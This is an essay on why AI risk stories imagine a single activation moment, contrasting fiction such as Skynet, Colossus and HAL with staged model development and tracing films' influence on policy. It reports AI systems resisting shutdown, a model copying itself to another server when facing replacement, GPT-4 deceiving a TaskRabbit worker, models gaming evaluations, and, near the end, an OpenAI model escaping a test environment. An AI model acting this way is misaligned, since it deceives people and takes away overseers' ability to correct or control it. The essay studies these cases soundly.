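# Why popular AI risk stories assume a single switch-on moment

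## Two accounts of how a dangerous AI begins

In stories about dangerous artificial intelligence, the danger usually begins at a specific moment. Engineers finish a machine and switch it on, it wakes up, and within hours nobody can stop it. The best-known example is Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Such stories rely on the switch-on account, in which an AI is harmless until one identifiable moment, after which it is dangerous and it is too late to stop it. People who build and regulate AI models generally use the process account, in which an AI becomes capable, and possibly dangerous, over many steps of training, testing, use and updating.

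Both accounts rest on the same fear, older than the electronic computer, that people will lose control of machines they have made. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces this fear from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in 1960. The two accounts differ on when people lose control, and therefore on when anyone could still intervene.

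### A finished machine and its switch

In the switch-on account, the machine is complete but inert until identifiable people activate it, and the danger begins with that single act. The only two safeguards are the decision whether to activate the machine and an off-switch to use afterwards. In fiction, the off-switch tends to fail or to be used too late.

Some technologies do have a moment like this. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the atomic bomb. The explosion made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the weapon's use immediately affected the war. Narayanan and Kapoor think the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that outperforms humans at a wide variety of tasks) will be neither obvious nor immediately consequential, though they argue that many people expect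 it to be both.

The idea of a single moment also appears in academic work on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and uses the name "decisive" for the hypothesis that the risk from superintelligent AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events. But Ord's wording does not place the event on the day the AI is first switched on, and the AI could be in use for years beforehand.

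### A model and its stages

A present-day AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Nobody writes them by hand. In deep learning, the method behind today's models, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One continuous effort of this kind, lasting from hours to months, is a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI system into six overlapping stages. A slightly finer division, with the end of the model's life included, looks like this:

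1. Data collection. Developers and data workers gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful content.
2. Pretraining. The model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. For a language model the result is a text predictor, which is not yet an assistant.
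3. Checkpoints. Along the way developers save copies of the weights. They can test such a copy, or go back to it if something later goes wrong.
4. Post-training. Further training, with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent (a system that pursues goals with tools such as a web browser).
5. Evaluation. Developers, and sometimes outsiders, test what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers typically go back and forth between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.
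6. Internal use. The developer's own staff put the model to work before the public can use it, or without ever releasing it.
7. Staged release. Outsiders get access in steps, with more people or fewer limits each time.
8. Updates. The developer watches how the model performs in use and adjusts it, often with more training, but without repeating the whole of pretraining.
9. Retirement. The developer stops offering the model.

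It is hard to say where in this sequence the machine begins. The European Commission (2025) faced this problem when writing guidelines for the EU's AI Act, since developers merge the weights of several models, compress them, and train one model on the outputs of another. It adopted the convention that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after it goes on the market. European regulators therefore have a starting moment, but the model can do almost nothing at that point.

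The public first meets a model on release day, but the model may have been at work inside the company for some time by then, so release doesn't reliably mark the moment it is switched on. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that leading developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. These models can also differ from what customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists different configurations, privileged access and high-stakes applications among the distinguishing features of internal use, and notes that governments and the public can see very little of it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), most uses of the word "deploy" could cover more than a public release, and some definitions explicitly include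 a company's own use.

### Four events in one scene

In an activation scene, the machine starts running, it becomes conscious or self-aware, its abilities suddenly increase, and people lose control of it, all within the same minute. A viewer has little reason to tell these four events apart.

A jump in an AI's abilities, its public release, the loss of human control over it and the start of consciousness can happen separately. Suppose a company trains a model over one summer. In July a new checkpoint solves programming problems that the last one could not, but it sits on a test machine and its developers can delete it. In September the finished model starts answering customers' questions about parcels, with the same abilities it had before its release. Three years later a shipping firm has handed all its scheduling to the same model, by then out of date, and has let go everyone who knew how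 to do the job. The managers find that they cannot take the work back except at ruinous cost. They have lost control, in a small way, of a system that has neither improved nor become conscious. And if a modest program in a university laboratory turned out to have experiences, consciousness would have arrived without a jump in ability or a threat to anybody.

Running is the most ordinary of these events. Specialists call it inference, and it happens whenever someone uses a trained model, so a popular service starts its model many times a day. According to a skeptical commentary from the University of Sydney, a language model holds no goal internally, even when it works as an agent. Software outside the model holds the goal and feeds it back in at every cycle, and without that software and the prompt, nothing happens inside the model. An agent's loop can run for a long time without a person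 in it, but people still have to set it up.

Fiction and safety research differ most clearly over consciousness. *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, a page of frequently asked questions about AI safety, says the concern is about systems that pursue their goals competently and with indifference to human welfare, rather than the familiar plot in which an obedient tool "wakes up" and perhaps hates its makers. An older version of the page, *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for whom the worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions."

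One form of self-awareness does matter for safety. Researchers use the term situational awareness for a model's ability to report facts about itself and recognize its circumstances. For example, a model may correctly identify itself as Claude, made by Anthropic, or recognize that it is being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this purely as observable behavior, which doesn't show whether the model has inner experience. An unconscious system could still be dangerous if it behaved well when observed and differently elsewhere. Situational awareness is therefore a partial real counterpart to the machine that wakes up in fiction, but researchers can test for it, and it can come in degrees.

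The FAQ page on malevolence and consciousness takes the possibility of a jump in abilities seriously, but places it between one model and the next. A language model such as GPT-5.1 is a fixed structure that does not learn from its inputs once its initial training is over, so a leap inside one running system would make no sense at present. On this view the jump, if it comes, happens at the developer's site while a new system is being trained, and the people closest to it may learn of it only when they test the result. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, and developers also add software that lets a model plan and use tools. The same weights can therefore do more after somebody changes what surrounds them, so anyone who predicts a jump has to say which kind they mean. Helen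 Toner (2026) likewise asks people who use "AGI" to announce that everything will change to name the milestone that will cause the change, for instance the full automation of AI research, and explain why.

Unlike the other three, loss of control describes a relation between a system and the people around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the active form, the system would need the capability to undermine control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to place the system where it had the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts passive cases, in which people cede control. It allows that loss of control may involve one system or many, and may happen by accident or by intent.

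Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability, which is what a system can do on specified tasks, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. Because power depends on the access people grant, they reject the idea that AI development has a critical point past which humans can no longer stay in control. The distinction is a good one, but the conclusion also depends on people actually withholding that power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives and regulation to ensure that they do. Someone who doubts this can accept everything they write about capability and still expect humans to lose control.

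### Where people can step in

An oversight point is an event at which someone can inspect an AI system and decide whether work on it continues, so a test that cannot delay the work does not count. The switch-on account has one oversight point, just before activation. The process account allows for many, if people set them up. Companies may sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories choose "trigger points" for lighter tests throughout a model's life, which they can define by elapsed time, computing power used in training, stage of development or who has access. At a minimum, they must carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and if they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

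An intervention window is the period in which people can notice a problem and correct it before the harm is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Developers might then check a model a dozen times within the window and miss the fault every time. Even if they notice the fault, an agent that acts on its own may do damage before anyone can intervene. People may have a few seconds to stop a particular action by a model that took a year to build, so slow development does not by itself guarantee a long window.

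An irreversible step is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only with extreme difficulty. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the distinction between these two cases, because there is still reason to plan for a recovery that is extremely difficult but possible. The clearest irreversible step in ordinary AI development is publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall them, even if it later discovers a problem with the model. Shutting a model down, the last resort in films, can be much easier to reverse. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026,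 was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

### Gradual and irreversible at once

A gradual process can reach a point of no return, just as a sudden switch-on can. Publishing a model's weights, for example, takes an instant but comes after months of gradual work. The same can happen on a larger scale. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust in institutions, weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger may be small, and someone who studied only that event would see a sudden catastrophe and miss the harms that had accumulated over the years before it.

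The point of no return may also come long before any visible harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on futures in which humanity's potential or core values slowly erode. Bostrom wrote that such a decline could take a long time, but that near-term choices may determine whether it happens.

Pessimism about AI doesn't depend on a sudden start either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of its online supplement, *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, describes their forecasts as "about endpoints, not pathways". In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they consider abrupt threshold effects decently likely, but their argument requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass people. Thresholds matter to them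 because they would cut the time left to react. They also doubt, in *The Lemoine Effect*, that any one tripwire will alarm the world into action. Narayanan and Kapoor, at the other end of the debate, concede that AI systems might come to improve themselves without limit, with some discontinuous effects, and want early warning systems for this. A person's view of how fast AI will change is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

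When a film, a forecast or a law depends on a single moment, we can ask whether that moment came from an argument about machines or from the needs of a plot. We can also ask whether it matches any step in the training, release or use of an actual model, and which of the four events that step involves. People who believe in the moment will put their safeguards there, and may leave other points unprotected.

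## Skynet and the activation scene in science fiction

In James Cameron's film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), one short speech covers the history of Skynet. A friendly Terminator, a robot from the future, tells Sarah Connor how this military computer will start a nuclear war in two years. An essay by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the speech while comparing the *Terminator* films with real worries about AI. The speech gives the precise minute when the machine wakes up, but most of it describes what happens before then.

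### The 25 days before 2:14 a.m.

In the Terminator films, Cyberdyne supplies the computers for the American military's stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and never fail. Congress funds Skynet, and the system goes online on August 4, 1997. The military removes human decisions from strategic defense, and Skynet's learning then speeds ahead "at a geometric rate". On August 29, at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time, the machine becomes aware of itself. The operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches nuclear missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies in the United States.

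25 days pass between the switch-on and the disaster, and the four events an activation scene usually combines happen at different times. Skynet starts running on August 4, its abilities grow for weeks, and it becomes conscious on August 29. People lose control of it in two steps. They hand it decisions about nuclear weapons well before the end, and on the last night they discover that they can't take those decisions back.

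Something grows at a geometric rate when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, whether quickly or slowly. If Skynet's abilities doubled every week, they would grow about twelvefold in 25 days. If they doubled every day, they would grow more than 33 million times, and on August 24 Skynet would still have only about 3 percent of its final ability. The operators might then see little to alarm them for most of the month, so they could have much less than 25 days to respond. Geometric growth has no distinct point that would correspond to 2:14 a.m., so Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, had to add self-awareness to create a single moment of change.

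Congress could have voted down the Skynet funding bill, and the generals could have kept a person in the chain of command. The Terminator's account in the sequel doesn't mention anyone testing the machine while it learns. The first intervention he describes is the attempt to shut Skynet down, which sets off the war. skluug stresses that Skynet shows no hatred of humanity in the first two films. In the 1984 original, a soldier from the future says that it saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond", and in the sequel it is defending itself. If that is right, self-awareness alone doesn't explain the attack. The operators might have done better to disconnect the missiles before trying to shut Skynet down, though Cameron doesn't indicate whether they still could.

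The heroes of *Terminator 2* act much earlier than the operators do. They learn that Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne, is designing a new processor by studying a broken chip from the first Terminator. "It didn't work, but it gave us ideas," Dyson explains, as quoted in Filmsite's summary of the film. He helps them blow up the laboratory two years before Skynet is due to go online. Most of the plot concerns this intervention during development, which seems to succeed. In the 2003 sequel, it has only delayed the war, because the US military's own software developers have gained access to Cyberdyne's patents.

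People who retell the film tend to drop the 25 days between August 4 and August 29. The Filmsite summary leaves out August 4 and has Skynet become self-aware "by late August 1997", when it is too late to disarm it. Cox (1997), in the essay *Terminator 2*, quotes the screenplay at length but tells this part from memory of the film: on Judgment Day, Skynet became self-aware, its creators tried to destroy it, and it fought back. Garden of Memory's blog post *Judgment Day* (2025) marks the 28th anniversary of August 29, 1997. Three retellings are a small sample, but they preserve the day, or roughly the day, more than the minute. Cameron made August 29 easy to remember by having a voice announce at the start of the film that three billion people died that day, whereas August 4 comes up in the middle of a conversation in a car.

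### Earlier machines and the people who started them

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has a famous activation scene but no switch. Victor Frankenstein, a student who has worked in secret for nearly two years, brings a body to life at about one in the morning in November. Shelley says almost nothing about his method, and the crackling laboratory equipment comes from the 1931 film. Victor makes the decision alone, and he can't take it back because he runs out of the room in disgust and the creature is gone by the next day.

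The creature is not yet dangerous at that point. Cox describes it as a "blank slate" that hides for several months in a shed, learns to speak by watching the family next door through a hole in the wall, and wants to be good. It shows itself to the family's blind old man, who welcomes it, but the others come home and beat it. By Victor's own count, nearly two years pass between the creature's first breath and its first killing. Victor also gets a second chance to decide whether to create such a being, when the creature asks for a companion. He half builds one, then thinks about what the pair might do and tears the body apart. In this report's terms, he reaches an oversight point and stops the work, although the creature takes revenge on him for it.

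Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story of about a page, is the purest example of the switch-on account. A man named Dwar Ev solders a last connection with gold before an audience of trillions, then throws a switch that joins the computers of 96 billion planets into one machine. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks whether there is a God, and the machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses it shut.

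Even here, the computers are already running on their separate planets, and the switch only connects them. Nobody tests the combined machine on a smaller scale first. Dwar Reyn picks a question that no single computer had been able to answer, so he has no way to check the reply.

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", engineers accidentally create a mind when they join the world's telephone exchanges by satellite. Soon afterwards, every telephone on Earth rings. The SF Encyclopedia attributes the AI's emergence to the network's connectivity. It dates the story to the January 1964 issue of *Playboy*, while History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives the date as 1961. The latter page includes a passage in which the journalist John Markoff compares the network's behavior to that of a newborn baby. The network causes chaos as it takes over financial,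 transport and military systems. The engineers had decided only to improve the telephone service, and by the time they understand what they have done, they depend on the network too heavily to stop it.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the elected president of a future United States of North America decides to hand the nuclear arsenal to a computer. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the president is eager to activate it, while its designer, Charles Forbin, has misgivings. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, the president then tells the world that since eight o'clock that morning "the defense of the free world, has been the responsibility of a machine".

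Colossus's builders designed it so that nobody can switch it off. Once it has started, "no human being can touch Colossus". SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* gives their reasons: the machine takes in information faster than any person, feels no fear or hatred, and lets the country spend less on its army. Sealing it off also makes some sense as deterrence, since an enemy who could reach the controls could disarm the country.

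The trouble in *Colossus* starts after eight o'clock. According to the publisher Hachette Australia, the computer learns to think independently of Forbin's team and processes data more than 100 times faster than expected. Then it asks to communicate with Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, which alarms Forbin because it should not be able to ask for anything. The team notices the problem while there may still be time to act, but its attempts to stop or slow the link between the two computers fail, and the combined machine ends up with the world's nuclear weapons. In the 1970 film, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the president praises the newly activated computer as the perfect defense system before it develops ambitions of its own and ignores all commands.

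HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has an exact starting date but only becomes dangerous years later. The mathematician I. J. Good advised on the film, which doesn't show who started HAL. As the astronaut Dave Bowman disconnects him, about nine years after that date, HAL says that he became operational at a plant in Urbana, Illinois, on January 12, 1992 (1997 in Clarke's novel of the same name), and that an instructor taught him a song. As skluug notes, HAL turned against the crew because they discussed shutting him down, which he saw as a threat to the mission. Bowman is able to undo the activation by pulling out HAL's memory units one by one, but by then four of the five astronauts on board are dead.

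Of these works, only Brown's puts the switch-on, the danger and the failed attempt to reverse it into the same minute. In the others, things go wrong over a longer time, partly because people have run away, given up their controls or put too much trust in a machine with a good record. Much of the switch-on account comes from how people remember these stories.

### Minds that nobody switches on

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer wakes up because its owners keep adding parts. The authority that runs a lunar colony installs the computer to calculate the paths of cargo launches, then gives it more jobs and attaches extra memory and circuits instead of buying more machines. By the third year, the computer has about one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has natural ones, and it becomes self-aware. Mannie, the technician who services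 it, is the only person to notice. He names it Mike and teaches it about jokes.

Mike, the computer in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, becomes a threat to Earth when Mannie and his friends recruit him for a revolution, not when he wakes up. The colonists then use the cargo launcher to bombard the planet with rocks. Nobody decided to create Mike, so nobody had a chance to refuse. The cause of his awakening is gradual, but Heinlein still has him wake up at a threshold.

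Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) has no single switch-on moment. A company sells digients, digital animals that begin with little more than an ability to learn, and human trainers raise them in a virtual world. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* calls the book a sophisticated exploration of what a relationship with such an artificial mind might mean. After the company closes, a few owners keep raising their digients for years, at growing expense, while the software the digients run on becomes obsolete. An owner can suspend a digient or restore it from a saved copy, much as developers return to a checkpoint. Ana, one of the trainers, concludes that if a person needs twenty years in the world to acquire common sense, a digient will need about as long.

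Chiang's book has no night when the digients get out of control. The characters argue over how much independence to give them and who will pay for their upkeep, and they have to keep making these decisions. Both books won Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction, so a story about AI can succeed without an activation scene.

### Why writers keep using the scene

One explanation is that a plot needs something to happen. The Royal Society report, produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It argues that storytelling favors conflict because a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, a project researcher, applies the same reasoning to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which are meant to keep his fictional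 robots safe. If the laws worked perfectly, Dihal says, "there would be no story!" Workshop participants also heard about an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

This explains why fictional machines so often rebel, but it is less good at explaining why they do so all at once. A conflict can build for years. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots have been on sale for a long time before they revolt. The need to save time would better explain the suddenness. Brown had only a page to fill, and Cameron had to fit Skynet's history into a car journey. The makers of the 1931 *Frankenstein* had a different need, which was to show on screen what Shelley had described in a few vague lines. The Royal Society report uses the demands of visual storytelling to explain why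 fictional AIs have bodies. Applying the point to the moment of activation is a reasonable guess.

Money probably helps keep a successful scene in circulation. The Royal Society report quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films on the basis of past films, and gives this as a reason why the *Terminator* series has shaped public ideas of AI since 1984. British news outlets also often illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator, because it is familiar and quick to use. Habits like these can explain how the scene spread once it was popular, but not why it became popular.

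Creation myths are another possible explanation, and some of the evidence comes from the writers themselves. Shelley's subtitle is *The Modern Prometheus*, and Clarke put Frankenstein in his title. In *Colossus*, a colleague tells Forbin that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that everyone else should have to read it. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on organism.earth, describes an "aura of doom or horror" around stories about thinking machines and links it with Prometheus, Faust and above all Frankenstein.

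The oldest stories don't fit this explanation well. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices, who are already at work when Homer introduces them and never rebel. A closer match is the medieval rumor that the scholar Roger Bacon built a bronze head that could answer any question. In Robert Greene's Elizabethan play about Bacon, the head speaks three times while Bacon sleeps, but the servant on watch fails to wake him, and a hammer smashes the head. The Royal Society report interprets such tales as warnings against claiming divine powers. Writers could adopt that moral without the single moment, as Shelley's slow-moving plot shows.

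Japanese fiction suggests that inherited stories do matter. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with friendlier Japanese ones, such as the robot cat Doraemon. But the comparison covers how the machines behave, not how they start up. The main report covers only the English-speaking West, focusing on Britain, and is a record of discussions rather than a systematic review.

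The design of early computers may also have influenced the activation scene. Brown's machine has a hum, flashing lights and a panel miles long, and he mentions relays, the electrical switches in some early computers. Skynet has changed along with real technology. In 1991 it was a defense system that its operators tried to unplug, in 2003 it was software on thousands of servers, and in *Terminator Genisys* (2015) it was an operating system for people's devices. The 2015 film still has a countdown to the moment Skynet goes online. Shelley wrote more than a century before electronic computers, and Clarke's telephone network was never off, so the power switch explains some details of these scenes but probably not why the stories have a moment of activation.

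The psychological explanation is that people tend to think of consciousness as all or nothing. If a machine either has an inner life or lacks one, there must be a first moment when it has one, and a writer can give that moment a time. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness can have borderline cases. Heinlein's story lends the explanation some support, because Mike wakes up even after years of gradual additions. But a few novels and films are weak evidence of what people in general believe. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask audiences whether they see consciousness as all or nothing, and check whether those who do find activation scenes more believable.

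skluug has a simpler explanation for stories about rogue AI: people write them because AI might really turn on humanity. The essay calls *The Terminator* a fairly faithful picture of a fast takeoff, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone, while noting that other researchers expect different kinds of failure. It also concedes that the films make the war between humans and machines a roughly fair fight, presumably because there would otherwise be no movie. Cameron may have had a real possibility in mind, but the activation scene can't have started with the modern argument for a fast takeoff. Shelley and Brown had both published theirs before Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

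## How films reached presidents, parliaments and the public

Politicians have cited films about dangerous machines for decades, but a citation alone doesn't show that a film changed anything. A general may use a famous name from a film for a problem his staff already knew about. To show influence, we need to know what officials were planning before they saw the film and what they did differently afterwards. We can then ask whether they adopted the idea that a machine turns dangerous at a single moment, or only a broader worry about computers.

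### WarGames and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military replaces the crews of its missile silos with a computer. A teenager looking for new games dials into the computer by accident and starts what he thinks is a simulated nuclear war. The computer then tries to win the war with real missiles. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened.

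Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that the following Wednesday Reagan retold the plot of *WarGames* to his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

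Two declassified CIA papers are consistent with this account but do not confirm it, since neither mentions a film. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive. Its cover note records that a National Security Council official set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, twelve weeks after the screening. Its draft added computers, which the note describes as a significant change of scope. In the other paper, an official compared the two directives and observed that the 1977 directive did not specifically address computers.

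In October 1983, the GAO, the government's auditor, also called for a comprehensive new policy in its testimony *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*. That summer, the FBI had caught the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had already warned in 1967 that intruders could get into any network that people used from unprotected locations. Kaplan describes how the screenwriters of *WarGames* later asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He said it was, because some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The film brought Ware's warning to President Reagan 16 years after he wrote it. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, knew the Reagans through his parents. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How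 the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls arranging the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan.

This is strong evidence that the film brought the problem to the president's attention, and fair evidence that it hastened the directive. It is harder to show that the film affected what officials wrote, since Ware and others had known for years what was wrong.

The final policy, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals with foreign spies, terrorists and criminals who intercept messages or break into computers. It does not mention a machine taking control of missiles, as happens in *WarGames*. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that officials put more people in charge of weapons systems after Reagan saw the film, but nothing in the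 policy's released text supports this. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the screening, denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union.

Congress also focused on hackers. Its members watched clips of *WarGames* in hearings on anti-hacking law, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). The resulting law grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress later overrode part of NSDD-145 because it gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, authority over civilian computers.

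### Films that supplied the words

The evidence is much weaker for President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, the Associated Press reporters Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote that Biden had spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching the *Mission: Impossible* film *Dead Reckoning Part One*. Its villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

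Boak and O'Brien gave the film two short paragraphs in a long article about months of meetings. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software turn three seconds of a voice into an entire fake conversation. Such fakes led him to prioritize labeling AI-generated content. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. None of the provisions described in the article has an obvious connection to the Entity. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, calls the film's role "modest at best".

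Other outlets then made the anecdote the main story. *Entertainment Weekly* reported that Biden had signed the order "after watching new Mission: Impossible movie", and Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" him to sign it. The headlines reduced months of meetings to one evening's viewing. Drezner checked several such articles and found that they added nothing about the order to the original report.

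The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics opens by citing Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as examples of how long people have imagined building intelligent machines. An annex asks designers to include kill switches, a term that returned in 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act. The stories may not have inspired this request, since EU law already required emergency stops on most industrial machinery and much of the resolution is about who should pay when a robot injures someone.

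Fiction may have had more influence on another idea in the resolution, that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" in law. More than 150 experts objected to this idea in a 2018 open letter and blamed it partly on a view of robots distorted by science fiction. The resolution was not binding, and the European Commission didn't take up the idea. The members of parliament also mentioned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but they didn't describe a moment when a machine would wake up.

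In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared an autonomous weapon to a Terminator with no conscience (Kellman and Bahr, 2026, *James Cameron tried to warn us*). His "Terminator conundrum", which took only its name from the cinema, was that such machines might make life-and-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. The Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so the film can't have prompted it. Selva's problem doesn't require a Skynet moment, because a weapon that works exactly as intended would raise it.

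Frightening language about AI can also reach governments without a film. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace her words to a statement by the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories included prominent AI researchers.

### How a retelling makes a moment

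Accounts of real AI tests can also turn into activation scenes if they leave out enough of what happened. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could get help from people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the story on television and in *The New York Times*. In his version, GPT-4 fails to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It goes to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asks a worker for help. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 claims to have a vision impairment, and the worker solves the puzzle.

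Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) compares Harari's version with the transcripts. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person and said it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and passed its messages to the worker. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker knew how to solve captchas. OpenAI's published report on GPT-4 also leaves out the prompts and the help, so Harari didn't invent his version. Quanta corrected the essay a few days later because it had misdescribed how people guided the model.

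When a retelling leaves out the researchers, a series of prompts and reminders looks like a single decision by a machine. The listener also doesn't learn that people could have ended the test at any step. Even with the researchers included, GPT-4 gave the worker a false excuse. Quanta Magazine explains the excuse as a statistically likely thing for someone called Mary Brown to write. That may well be how GPT-4 arrived at it, but it still deceived the worker.

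The essay makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In July 2025 Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it. In the test that the essay identifies as the source, the researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and shown it how to do the copying. Hinton replied that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. He also argued, independently of the anecdote, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realize it has to survive to achieve any goal we give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees with him about how intelligence works, and a fuller account of the test won't settle that. She argues that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start by gathering resources and making sure that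 nobody can stop her.

An AI system can evidently take serious actions that nobody asked for, whether or not it wants to live. Quanta Magazine concluded that there is no reason to fear AIs will develop a will to live and turn on us, unless we tell them to. Three months later, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers, on a day some people now call "Skynet Day".

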